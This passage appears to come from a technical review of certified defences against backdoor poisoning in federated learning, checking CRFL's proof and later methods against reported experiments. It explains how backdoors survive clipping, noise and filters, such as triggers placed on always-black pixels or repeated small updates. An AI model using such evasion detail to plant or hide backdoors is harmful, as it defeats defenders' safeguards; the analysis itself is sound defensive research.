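Xie and colleagues say that how to calculate L efficiently for general neural networks is an open question. For many networks, neither L nor β has a finite value because the networks use the ReLU, a very common building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

*Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025) proves that no finite β exists for a network with a single unit that computes max(0, wx + b), where the loss is half the squared error. Suppose that x and the correct output are both 1. If w + b is slightly below zero, the output stays at zero when the weights change a little, so the gradient is zero. If w + b is slightly above zero, the gradient is close to (−1, −1), which has length 1.41. Two sets of weights on either side of this boundary can be arbitrarily close together,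 yet their gradients still differ by about 1.41. β must bound the ratio of the gradient difference to the distance between the weights, and this ratio grows without limit as that distance shrinks.

The gradient jumps in the same way if the weights stay fixed and the input x crosses the boundary, so L isn't finite either. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation makes β finite, but Katende shows that β grows without limit as the approximation approaches the ReLU. He also points out that ReLU training can still be stable in practice, because the gradient changes smoothly as long as the weights don't cross a boundary.

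Measurements along a training run can't replace a global constant. *Flatland* (2026) reports how fast the gradient changed along the training steps of three networks on three data sets, and concludes that the losses weren't smooth everywhere, even in the directions that training took. The paper describes its measurements as lower estimates, but a certificate needs an upper limit that also holds at weights the measured run never visited.

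If all parts of a network are smooth, an operator can calculate an upper limit on how much the network stretches its input by multiplying the maximum stretch factors of its layers. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) calls this product a loose bound. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can stretch an input by a factor of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged. With ten such layers, the product is 1,024 and the true factor is still 1. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) explains that the layers of a network can't always all reach their maximum stretch on the same input.

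Depth makes the problem worse. In the experiments in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), estimates of the stretching factor rose exponentially with the number of layers and depended much less on their width. All three papers study how a network's output responds to its input, whereas CRFL's proof depends on how the gradient responds. But the gradient for one layer's weights also depends on all the other layers, so a limit calculated layer by layer contains the same kind of product.

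### Noise in large models

Even with perfect constants, the noise would be a problem for a large model, because its total length is about σ√d in a model with d weights. The next table applies this formula to models from earlier experiments. Its last column shows the σ that would keep the noise as short as in CRFL's MNIST model.

| Model | Weights | Length of noise at σ = 0.01 | σ for a length of 0.89 |
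|---|---|---|---|
| CRFL's MNIST classifier | 7,850 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Digit network of McMahan and colleagues | 199,210 | 4.5 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-18 of Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 2.7 million | 16 | 0.0005 |
| Their Reddit predictor | 10 million | 32 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-2 | 120 million | 110 | 0.00008 |

Keeping the length of the noise constant in a model with more weights requires a smaller σ, which also reduces the certified radius. Everything else being equal, the certified radius for GPT-2 would be less than a hundredth of the radius for a model with 7,850 weights.

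The total length is only a rough guide to the damage, which depends on how much noise reaches the output. In a layer whose units each have 1,000 inputs, the weights commonly start at a size of about 0.03. Noise of 0.01 per weight then makes each unit's output vary by about a third of its normal size. If every layer adds the same amount of noise and passes on what it receives, the noise is as large as the signal after ten layers. Logistic regression has only one layer, so the noise can't build up this way.

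Training may teach a network to tolerate some weight noise, because clients in CRFL start each round from noisy weights. Image classifiers learn to tolerate noisy pixels in a similar way, by training on noisy images. But an image classifier can be trained with fresh noise on every image, while CRFL's clients get one noisy model per round.

### Ways round the assumption

The simplest way to restore a convex loss is to freeze a pretrained network and let the clients train only a linear classifier on top of it. The frozen network turns each image into a list of features, and the classifier is a logistic regression on those features. With 512 features and ten classes, the classifier has 5,120 weights, so a noise vector with σ = 0.01 has a length of only about 0.72.

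The server can also have the clients scale every feature list to length 1, which removes the need for L. Each example's gradient then has a length of at most √2, so replacing an example with any other, including one with a different label, changes its gradient by at most 2√2, or 2.83. One attacker can move the global model by at most

Δ ≤ 2.83 × p γ τ η (q/n)

Without scaling, the invented example has a Δ of 0.0014 and a divergence of 0.01, which is low enough to certify a vote of 60 to 40 against any trigger and any relabelling. A scale factor of 20 raises the divergence to 4, which is too high to certify even a vote of 99 to 1. A vote of 90 to 10 can be certified up to a scale factor of about 7.

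These figures follow from the proof and don't measure how accurate such a classifier would be. Features of length 1 produce small gradients, so the clients might need a higher learning rate, which would lower the permitted scale factor in proportion. The pretrained network's features also have to suit the task, and the network has to be trustworthy, because the certificate doesn't cover a backdoor already in it.

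Weight decay, a penalty that pulls all the weights towards zero, can also restore convexity. Hardt and colleagues show that a penalty of strength μ lowers the stretching factor of a clean step from 1 + ηβ to 1 + η(β − μ), so the distance stops growing once μ reaches β. But a penalty that strong leaves the model little room to learn. A ten-class model with all its weights at zero has a loss of 2.3 and no penalty, so the best model's loss and penalty add up to at most 2.3. If β and μ are both 10, the best model's weights therefore have a length of at most 0.68. In a ResNet-18, noise with σ = 0.01 would be more than twenty times as long.

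Another approach is to bound only the weights that a poisoned training run could reach. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) describes an algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper bound on each weight during training. At every step, the algorithm calculates the smallest and largest gradient that any permitted poisoning could produce anywhere within these bounds, and widens the bounds to match. It works for ReLU networks and needs neither a convex loss nor a global constant.

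However, the limits can become very wide. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is w²/2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the weight could lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. An honest step shrinks the weight by a tenth, so the true range becomes −0.09 to 0.09. The algorithm combines the lowest weight with the largest gradient, although these can't occur together, and gets a range from −0.11 to 0.11. After 30 steps, its range extends to 1.74 on either side, while the true range extends to only 0.004. The algorithm's range grows by a factor of 1 + ηβ per step, as in the limit without convexity, even though this loss is convex.

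Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be loose, but for a different reason. Their algorithm picks the most harmful examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker would have to poison the same examples for all the weights. They developed the method for centralized training, where the algorithm has access to all the data. A federated server doesn't have the clients' data, so it couldn't run the calculation itself.

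The server can limit the effect of the attack round without convexity by clipping each client's update to a maximum length S. Two clipped updates differ by at most 2S, so one attacker can move the global model by at most 2pS, regardless of the scale factor or how the attacker produced the update. With p = 0.05, S = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the divergence is at most 0.5, just below the 0.511 that a vote of 90 to 10 can tolerate. Clipping requires a way to enforce the limit on individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides from the server. In a deep network, later honest training could still increase the distance between the poisoned and clean models.

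Reducing the attackers' share p helps in a similar way. In *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) have the server give less weight to clients whose past updates look suspiciously alike. The server then takes a weighted geometric median of the updates, which outliers affect less than an average, clips the model and adds noise. In tests on predicting loan status, they report a larger certified radius than earlier methods. Halving an attacker's share halves its effect on the global model, but that can't make up for a drift limit that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

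Adding noise to only some layers would shorten the noise vector, but this works only if the clients don't train the other layers. Suppose a weight without noise is 0.40 in the clean run and 0.41 in the poisoned one. That weight identifies the run with certainty, so the KL divergence between the two runs is infinite and the certificate fails. An attacker could also put the backdoor in the layers without noise. Chameleon, for example, works by changing the layers that produce an image's features.

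Small adapters reduce this difficulty. An adapter is a set of extra weights that the clients train while the original network stays frozen, so the server needs to add noise only to the adapter. A common design adds the product of two smaller matrices to an existing weight matrix. If the existing matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, the smaller ones can be 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. They have 16,000 weights in total instead of a million, so with the same standard deviation per weight, the norm of the noise is about eight times smaller.

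The loss is still not convex, even for an adapter with only two weights, a and b. If the product ab should be 1, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint, a = b = 0. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Adapters therefore reduce the noise but do not solve the problem of drift.

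## Certified accuracy as measured

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL with logistic regression on loan records from Lending Club, the MNIST digits, and EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits and letters. A single attacker attacked in one round, and every client then trained honestly until the model converged. The server certified each prediction with 1,000 noisy copies of the model and an error tolerance of 0.001. The learning rate was 0.001 and σ was 0.01 throughout.

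| | Loans | MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 9 | 10 | 47 |
| Clients | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Attack round | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Scale factor γ | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Poisoned share of each batch | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Local steps | 143 | 30 | 70 |
| Test inputs certified | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Largest possible radius | 0.52 | 1.99 | 1.16 |

The last row follows from CRFL's formula if all clients have equal shares. On the image data, the attacker added a small pixel pattern and changed the label to "0". On the loan data, the attacker raised two features that count overdue accounts and changed the label to a "Fully Paid" status. The trigger was very faint, with a length of 0.1 in all three cases. Split evenly between the two loan features, it adds 0.07 to each on a scale from 0 to 1.

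The experiments measured certified accuracy and the certified rate, which is the share of test inputs whose certified radius is at least a given value, whether or not the prediction is correct. They did not measure the attack success rate, so it is unclear how well such a faint trigger worked.

### The largest radius on MNIST

The largest possible radius on MNIST follows from the default settings. In round 10 the clipping norm ρ is 3, so L is 4.12. The attacker's share is 0.05, and its share, scale factor, number of steps, learning rate and poisoned fraction multiply to

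0.05 × 10 × 30 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00075

After Hoeffding's correction, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies counts as 94.1 to 5.9 percent, which gives K = 0.754. With C = 1, the radius is

√(0.754 × 0.01² / (2 × 4.12² × 0.00075²)) = 1.99

No test input can have a larger certified radius than one with a unanimous vote. Xie and colleagues describe the same cut-off in their results, where certified accuracy drops to zero beyond a critical radius.

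The radius of 1.99 is about twenty times the length of the trigger. A scale factor of 100 reduces it to 0.199, twice the trigger's length. One MNIST experiment, on attack timing, used two attackers, each with a scale factor of 100, and a larger value of L. The largest possible radius in that experiment is 0.055, so no certificate there could have covered the attackers' trigger.

With 10,000 noisy copies, a unanimous vote would give a radius of 2.62 instead of 1.99. Keeping 1,000 copies and raising the error tolerance to 0.01 would give only 2.11. In the experiments, too, more copies gave larger radii and the tolerance had little effect. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound when the vote is unanimous. With an exact binomial calculation, the lower bound for 1,000 votes out of 1,000 would be 99.3 percent, which would raise the radius to 3.07 from the same votes.

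Most votes seem to be nearly unanimous. When Zhou and colleagues ran CRFL on loan data with 20 clients and four attackers, the certified rate averaged 93 percent over all radii up to the maximum. If they spaced those radii evenly, the average certified radius across test inputs was about 93 percent of the maximum.

### How the results change with the settings

The radii shrank when Xie and colleagues increased the number of attackers, the scale factor or the poisoned share of each batch, and grew when they increased the number of clients. These results are weak evidence that the certificate is right, because all four quantities appear in the formula. Doubling the scale factor halves every calculated radius even if the attack doesn't change any votes. A more direct test would be to train a clean and a poisoned model with the same random numbers and count how many certified predictions differ.

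More noise during training let the server certify larger radii but also caused the model to make more mistakes. The noise in the final vote (σ = 0.01) reduced accuracy little by comparison. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a newer attack, F3BA, and raised the noise until the certified radius covered the trigger. CRFL then stopped the attack, but accuracy fell sharply.

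More training rounds raised certified accuracy but not the largest radius. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model improved as it converged, which widened its voting margins. The timing of the attack made little difference once enough honest rounds had followed. Results were also similar when the test inputs contained the trigger but kept their correct labels.

Replacing the ordinary average with Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA) produced much larger certified radii on MNIST and EMNIST. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' updates. An update far from the others gets a small weight, and CRFL's formula gives a larger radius when the weight is smaller.

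The experiments do not cover attacks that continue over many rounds. Xie and colleagues propose extending the proof to attacks at regular intervals by bounding the damage from each attack in turn.

### The swapped labels

The certified radii cover the trigger but not the changed labels. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and say L could also be worked out for changed labels.

The same proof gives an estimate of how much changing the labels would add to the attack. With the MNIST defaults and a unanimous vote, CRFL's bound holds only if the attack changes the gradient of each poisoned example by at most 8.2. Relabelling an image of length 8.9 changes its gradient by 12.6, so the bound doesn't cover the full attack on such an image, even though the radius of 1.99 is about 20 times the trigger's length of 0.1.

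The sharper drift limit, which is half the published one, allows the gradient to change by up to 16.4. This covers the new label and the trigger, which together change it by at most about 14.1. The limit is too small for images with a norm above about 10.4, such as digits drawn with thick strokes. With a scale factor of 100, it allows a change of only 1.6, and relabelling even a fairly thin digit exceeds that.

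Rose and Oprea make such differences explicit by setting separate limits on the number of altered training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. An operator can then see how allowing changed labels affects the size of the trigger that the certificate covers.

### One trained model or many

CRFL takes its votes from noisy copies of one trained model, but its proof concerns the models that repeated training would produce. In the code that Xie and colleagues published, one program trains the model, a second adds noise to the saved model, and a third calculates the certificates.

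The CRFL paper contrasts this procedure with RAB, a defence for centralized training that trains M models on M noisy data sets. It doesn't discuss whether votes from noisy copies of one trained model are enough for CRFL's proof. The formula suggests that they are not, as an extreme case shows.

Suppose the server reduces the noise in the final vote almost to zero. The 1,000 copies are then practically identical and give the same answer on almost every input, so K takes its largest value, 0.754. The radius depends on the noise in the attack round, and the noise in the vote affects it only through the last factor of C, which is already almost exactly 1. The server would therefore certify nearly every MNIST prediction at a radius of 1.99, including the prediction for an image almost on the border between a four and a nine, where a tiny difference between the clean and poisoned models could change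 the answer.

A milder version of this problem affects the experiments on noise. Xie and colleagues varied σ during training but kept it at 0.01 in the final vote. In the formula, raising the training noise from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the largest radius from 1.99 to 19.9. But the argument that holds for a single trained model uses the same random numbers in the clean and poisoned runs. It depends only on the noise in the vote and supports a radius of just 1.99. The problem does not arise in the default settings, where the two noise levels are equal.

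*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) avoids the mismatch by defining the vote jointly over random training and random test-time noise. The vote shares then refer to the same distribution as the proof, but estimating them requires many trained models.

### The distance between clean and poisoned models

On MNIST, the distance between the clean and poisoned models shrank after the attack, whether it took place in round 20, 40 or 60. Xie and colleagues see this as support for their theorem that the divergence between the two runs falls in later rounds.

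With the MNIST settings, however, the theorem predicts almost no such fall. Honest training must have brought the models closer together, an effect the theorem doesn't include. The measurement therefore supports that effect, which isn't guaranteed in a deep network because its loss isn't convex.

A backdoor can remain even after a large fall in distance. In logistic regression, the gradient for a weight is the brightness of its pixel multiplied by the prediction error. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, with brightness zero, so an attacker can put the trigger there and honest training will never change the weights attached to those pixels.

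Suppose an attack shifts the ordinary weights by a total length of 0.30 and the corner weights by 0.04. The distance between the clean and poisoned models is then about 0.303. Once honest training has corrected all the ordinary weights, the distance falls by 87 percent, to 0.04. The corner weights still respond to the trigger as strongly as before, except for changes from the server's clipping and noise.

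Deep networks have many more places where a backdoor can survive, and in the experiments with SPA, one backdoor still worked after 900 honest rounds. To tell whether a backdoor is gone, researchers have to measure its attack success rate as well as the distance between models.

### The whole-process method

Later methods add to CRFL's clipping and noise. According to Zhou and colleagues, a 2023 method by Walter and co-authors adds noise to the averaged model several times and keeps the version with the highest certified accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' own whole-process method tries to reduce the attackers' shares before the server clips the model.

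The server stores each client's past updates and measures how similar in direction these histories are for every pair of clients. A client's suspicion score is its highest similarity to any other client. The method assumes that attackers send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients' updates differ because their data differ.

An honest client can resemble an attacker by chance, so the server reduces its similarity to any client with a higher score. If two clients have a similarity of 0.6 and their scores are 0.6 and 0.9, the less suspicious client's similarity becomes 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4. The server then turns the scores into weights and uses a logarithmic function to push high and low weights further apart. (As printed, this function gives the least suspicious client an infinite weight, so a working program has to cap it.)

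The server combines the updates using a weighted geometric median. It starts from their weighted average, reduces the influence of updates far from it, and repeats the calculation until the result converges. It then clips the model and adds noise, as in CRFL.

The certificate uses CRFL's formula with the final weights instead of the usual shares. Zhou and colleagues tested it on the loan data, again with logistic regression. The server must read every client's updates in every round, which ordinary secure aggregation would prevent.

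The next table shows the paper's results with four attackers. The radii are the largest for any test input, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Clients | Radius, CRFL | Radius, CRFL with RFA | Radius, whole-process method | Accuracy, CRFL | Accuracy, whole-process method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 41,500 | 70.2% | 73.4% |
| 20 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 24,000 | 71.7% | 76.8% |
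| 30 | 1.59 | 0.50 | 5,590 | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| 40 | 2.12 | 1.73 | 940 | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| 50 | 2.65 | 2.09 | 309 | 63.8% | 77.9% |

For CRFL with RFA and 20 clients, the paper's main results list the logarithm of the radius as 0.4591, but a later experiment lists it as −0.4591 for what appears to be the same run, with identical accuracy. The table uses the negative value, which also fits the neighbouring results better.

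CRFL's radii rise exactly in proportion to the number of clients, as the formula requires. RFA, a robust averaging method, lowers the radii in the loan experiment, although Xie and colleagues found that it raised them on MNIST and EMNIST. In these runs, RFA gave half to three quarters of the attackers more weight than the average client. The clients represented different US states, so honest updates may have varied enough for the attackers' updates to lie closer to the centre.

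The whole-process radii are far larger than any possible attack on these data. A loan record has 90 features between 0 and 1, so no change to a record can be longer than 9.5. Taken literally, a radius of 24,000 means the attackers could rewrite every feature of their poisoned records without changing the best-protected prediction.

That conclusion depends on a step in CRFL's proof that doesn't hold for the whole-process method. In CRFL, each client has the same share in the poisoned run as in the clean run, so the honest clients' updates cancel out when the proof compares the two models. In the whole-process method, the shares depend on the updates, so an attack can change the honest clients' shares, in which case their updates no longer cancel. Zhou and colleagues state the new radius in terms of the final weights, and the formula has no term for this change.

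Suppose 16 of 20 equal clients send an update of +0.02 for a single weight. The other four would send +0.05 if they were honest, making the average 0.026. If they attack instead, and the server detects them perfectly and reduces their shares to zero, the average is 0.02. The two models differ by 0.006, but the formula gives a distance of zero and an infinite radius because the attackers' shares are zero. With σ = 0.01, the actual divergence is 0.18, which exceeds the limit for a vote of 75 to 25. The same objection applies to the large radii that Xie and colleagues calculated for RFA.

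Other radii in the comparison have a similar weakness. Krum has the same largest radius as CRFL in every setting. But Krum accepts only one update, so an attacker's share is 0 or 1, never one divided by the number of clients. Zhou and colleagues also report radii for RFA and their own method without noise, although CRFL's proof depends on noise.

The accuracy figures don't depend on the proof. The whole-process method was 3.2 to 14.1 percentage points more accurate than CRFL across eight combinations of clients and attackers. It ranged from 0.5 points less accurate to 1.7 points more accurate than RFA without added noise. Most of the gain over CRFL therefore seems to come from the geometric median, which RFA also uses.

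The method also gave every attacker a below-average weight in all eight combinations. It did the same in a separate run with a single attacker, where the reported radius was about 19,600. The rationale for the method does not easily explain that attacker's below-average weight, because a lone attacker has no other attacker to resemble.

Zhou and colleagues average certified accuracy over all radii up to the largest one that each method reaches. With 20 clients and four attackers, their method averages 76.1 percent and CRFL averages 69.0 percent, but the two averages cover very different ranges of radii. The certified rate can also be high for an inaccurate model. In the same setting, a simpler defence that clips each update and adds noise had an average certified rate of 99.4 percent but an accuracy of only 57.6 percent.

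When Zhou and colleagues raised σ from 0.005 to 0.03 in their own method, accuracy fell from 77.8 to 68.1 percent and the largest radius grew by a factor of about 49. With fixed shares and unanimous votes, the radius could grow only sixfold under the formula, so much of the growth must come from changes in the attackers' weights. They also report two radii for the default setting, 24,000 in the main comparison and 3,850 in the noise experiment, although accuracy, certified rate and certified accuracy are the same in both.

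## Attacks on clipping, noise and weight smoothing in deep networks

CRFL's certificate doesn't apply to deep networks, but a server can still clip a deep network's weights and add noise to them, and researchers can test whether this stops attacks. Some tested a version of this before CRFL existed and reached opposite conclusions.

### Clipping each update

*Sniper Backdoor* (Abad, Paguada and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment from *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) in which a subset of the clients trained a convolutional network for handwritten characters on poisoned data. The backdoor gave these clients' models unusually large norms, so the server capped the norm. The attack success rate dropped drastically while main-task accuracy stayed high. Clipping the updates and adding a little noise seemed to be enough to stop model replacement.

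In the invented example with 20 equal clients, a scaled update of −2.00 moved the weight from 0.40 to 0.319. If the server clips every update to a magnitude of at most 0.10, the −2.00 becomes −0.10 again and the weight ends up at 0.414, the same as without scaling.

Clipping cancels the scale factor, but the attacker can still send an update of the permitted length in every round. In the example, the attacker would have to take part in twenty rounds to move the model as far as one scaled update did. Honest clients normally undo much of this change between those rounds, unless their data contains nothing similar to the triggering inputs.

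That was the opening that Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues used in their reply of 2020, and their rare-input backdoors survived clipping.

The two results are compatible because one concerns a single very large update and the other many small ones. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of attack under one protocol, using CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and a handwritten-character dataset with 3,550 clients, 30 per round. A tenth of the clients were malicious, and the server picked clients at random. The attacks began once the model had converged.

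The repeated attacks lasted 300 rounds. Whenever the server picked a malicious client, that client poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each batch. In the model-replacement attack, malicious clients took part in only one round and scaled their updates. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, clipped updates | Handwriting, no defence | Handwriting, clipped updates |
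|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement, one round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed pixel pattern, repeated | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Pattern split among clients, repeated | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs, repeated | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| A3FL, repeated | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| IBA, repeated | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

So Sun and colleagues were right about model replacement, and Wang and colleagues about rare inputs. Clipping also reduces accuracy only slightly. When Dao and colleagues trained the handwriting model from scratch without an attack, its accuracy was 73.3 percent with clipped updates and 74.8 percent without. On CIFAR-10, clipping halved the lifespan of the fixed-pattern backdoor, from 263 rounds to 127, but the A3FL and IBA backdoors lasted until the experiment ended, with or without clipping.

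IBA trains a separate network to generate its triggers. On CIFAR-10, these triggers produced the target label up to 60 percent of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update. Limiting client updates cannot remove this part of the attack, and the same is true of DOPA's triggers.

These attackers were fairly strong. With 10 percent of clients malicious and ten clients selected per round, the server received one malicious update per round on average, far more than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The defence results also cover only images.

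Dao and colleagues built BackFed partly because published attacks are hard to compare. They report that A3FL became considerably weaker after they corrected what they regard as an error in its code, and that the Neurotoxin experiments used the same data set for poisoned training and for testing. The second finding is another reason to be cautious about the long lifespans claimed for Neurotoxin.

### Clipping the global model

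CRFL clips the global model instead, after the server has averaged the updates at full length.

In CRFL's MNIST experiments, the clipping limit on the model's norm was 3 in the attack round. An attacker could replace a model of norm 2.9 with a backdoored model of the same norm, and clipping would leave the new model unchanged. Two models within the limit can be up to 6 apart. This is why CRFL's certified radius shrinks as the attacker's scale factor grows, whereas under update clipping a larger scale factor stops helping the attacker once the update reaches the limit.

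The success of update clipping against model replacement is therefore not evidence that CRFL would stop that attack. BackFed, by Dao and colleagues, lists CRFL among the defences that a server applies after averaging, but reports no results for it.

### How much noise stops an attack

Fang and Chen tested the full CRFL defense on deep networks in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and the server picked clients at random. In the attack, F3BA, the attacker optimizes a trigger, trains on examples that contain it, and directly changes a small share of the weights.

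Fang and Chen tried noise levels between σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01. At 0.001, F3BA had a success rate of nearly 100 percent. DBA and Neurotoxin failed on Tiny ImageNet at the same noise level, but DBA also failed there when the server used plain averaging, so CRFL doesn't explain DBA's failure.

A simpler attack than F3BA also got past CRFL. Fang and Chen ran a reduced version of F3BA that only trained on triggered examples. After 100 rounds, it succeeded 84 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 66 percent on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 99 and almost 100 percent for the full attack.

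To stop F3BA in most rounds, CRFL had to add enough noise for the calculated radius to cover the trigger. This reduced the global model's main-task accuracy by nearly half compared with plain averaging. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 71.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 37.8 percent on Tiny ImageNet. If accuracy fell by the same proportion on both datasets, accuracy under CRFL would have been a little over 36 and 19 percent, respectively.

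This trigger takes a lot of noise to cover because it is large. On CIFAR-10 it was a 3×3-pixel square with three colour values per pixel. If those values lie between 0 and 1, the trigger can have a length of up to 5.2, about fifty times that of the trigger in CRFL's experiments. The networks are also larger, so even at σ = 0.001, the noise vector for a ResNet-18 with 2.7 million weights is longer than the one for CRFL's MNIST model at σ = 0.01.

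The radius in this test also wasn't a certificate, because the networks' loss isn't convex. F3BA stopped working once the calculated radius exceeded the trigger's size, but that could be because the noise had by then damaged everything the model had learned, including the backdoor.

Bulyan, a rule that discards outlying updates and averages the rest around their median, reduced accuracy less. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 71.7 to 61.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8 to 28.9 percent on Tiny ImageNet. With two malicious clients out of 20, Bulyan held F3BA's success rate to about 10 percent on both data sets after 100 rounds. With four, the rate rose to 61 percent on CIFAR-10 and 93 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Fang and Chen nevertheless consider Bulyan and CRFL the most helpful of the seven defences they tested, and recommend them where accuracy is already satisfactory or matters less.

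### Noise in the vote alone

The Sniper Backdoor experiments measure the effect of the vote without the rest of CRFL. The attacker is the server, which sends a backdoored model to one chosen client and a clean model to the others. Abad and colleagues used a convolutional network with 393,482 weights and a trigger of four white pixels in the corner of the image. Without a defence, the attack succeeded up to 99 percent of the time on MNIST and 96 percent on EMNIST.

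The smoothing test used 1,000 noisy copies of the model with σ = 0.01, the values Xie and colleagues had used. The attack success rate fell by less than 1 percent.

They left out clipping because it requires an honest server, although their list of settings includes a clipping threshold of 15. Adding noise during training also requires an honest server, since a malicious one has no reason to do it. A client could still add noise to the model it receives and hold its own vote, so this is a fair test of that step, but it doesn't measure how well CRFL as a whole works on a deep network.

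This result is expected when the votes come from noisy copies of a model that already contains a backdoor. Suppose the attacker's label leads by four standard deviations of the noise on a triggered image. Only about one copy in 32,000 would then vote for another label. If ordinary predictions have similar leads, any noise weak enough to preserve them will also preserve the backdoor.

If all 1,000 copies agree on the attacker's label, CRFL's formula gives the largest radius it can, even when the attack exceeds the limits that the proof assumes. In that case, the unanimous vote only means that the backdoor is robust to noise.

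Abad and colleagues also found that smoothing barely affected accuracy. The noise vector in their network had a length of about 6.3, seven times that in CRFL's MNIST model, so a deep network can tolerate a good deal of noise in some circumstances. Fang and Chen's networks may have lost much more accuracy because their server added noise in every training round as well as in the vote, or because their images were harder to classify. Neither experiment varies these factors separately, so the loss of nearly half the accuracy in Fang and Chen's set-up can't be assumed to apply to deep networks in general.

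### Why these attacks don't contradict the theorem

CRFL's theorem guarantees a prediction only if certain conditions hold, and both tests broke several of them.

| | CRFL's theorem | F3BA test | Sniper Backdoor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Convex | Not convex | Not convex |
| Attacker | Clients that poison data and scale their updates | Clients that also edit weights directly | The server |
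| Time of attack | One known round | Any round in which the server picks a malicious client | Near the end of training |
| Clipping and training noise | Both | Both | Neither |

A counterexample would need a convex loss, an attack within all the stated limits, and a certified prediction that differed between the poisoned model and the clean one. An attack success rate can't establish one, because it doesn't record which predictions were certified or what the clean model would have predicted.

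The tests do count against the hope that clipping and noise would protect deep networks in practice, even without a proof. Fang and Chen found no such protection at low noise, and at high noise they found it only with a trade-off that few operators would accept.

### Large and small malicious updates

Other defences in the BackFed comparison had similar weaknesses. FLAME is the closest to combining clipping and noise, because it also clips the updates that it doesn't discard as outliers. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-pattern attack had a success rate of 84.2 percent against FLAME, compared with 58.2 percent against no defence. Only 4 percent of the updates that FLAME discarded in attack rounds came from malicious clients, so discarding them probably gave the remaining malicious updates more influence.

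Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction, worked much better against attacks that use rare inputs. It cut their success rate to 2.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the handwriting data. But a handwriting model trained from scratch with this rule reached only 27.9 percent accuracy, so the rule can reduce accuracy even more than the noise did in Fang and Chen's test. None of the defences that Dao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 brought IBA's success rate below 60 percent.

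Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer an explanation for why single defences keep failing. They describe an attack by its expected deviation from honest training:

δ = ‖(expected honest update) − (expected malicious update)‖

When δ is large, malicious updates stand out, so a server can discard them or limit their effect. When δ is small, malicious updates get past these defenses, but the backdoor is weak enough for the server to remove by briefly training the model on clean data. A strong backdoor is harder to remove this way, because the extra training would have to change the model so much that its ordinary accuracy suffers.

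Suppose a filter catches every attack with a δ above 5, and retraining removes every backdoor with a δ below 3. Either defense alone leaves the attacker a wide range, but together they leave only the range from 3 to 5. A filter that caught every attack down to a δ of 3 would close that gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that such a perfect overlap exists.

Fenaux and colleagues tested new combinations of defences against an attacker who knows the server's rule, all its settings and every honest update before sending anything. Real attackers rarely know this much, so a defence that withstands this attacker should also hold against weaker ones. Attacks tailored in this way broke 13 existing defences, some of them combinations, with at most four malicious clients out of 20 and sometimes with just one. Three of the new combinations withstood the attacks in every setting tested. Each combines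 retraining on clean data with one of three existing methods: FLAME, Krum or a filter called Multi-Metrics.

None of these three combinations uses weight smoothing, so their success is not evidence that smoothing works. In theory, smoothing is a defence against small deviations, because CRFL's guarantee covers only attacks that move the global model a short distance compared with the noise. At σ = 0.01 and with a vote of 90 to 10, the guarantee covers a shift of up to about 0.01. With 20 equal clients, one malicious update can then differ from an honest one by a distance of about 0.2. Smoothing would therefore need to be combined with a defence that limits larger deviations, and clipping each update is an obvious candidate.

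Some of the BackFed results also fit the theory poorly. The theory predicts that a filter such as Krum works better the further malicious updates lie from honest ones. On CIFAR-10 with Krum, the repeated fixed-pattern attack succeeded 5.1 percent of the time, but model replacement, which uses much larger updates, succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum failed to filter out the scaled updates because they lay close to each other, though far from the honest ones. This may not be a true counterexample, since the theory assumes that most updates are honest. There were ten malicious clients and ten places per round, so there was no honest majority if they all attacked in the same round. On the handwriting data, Krum reduced the success rate of model replacement to 0.6 percent.

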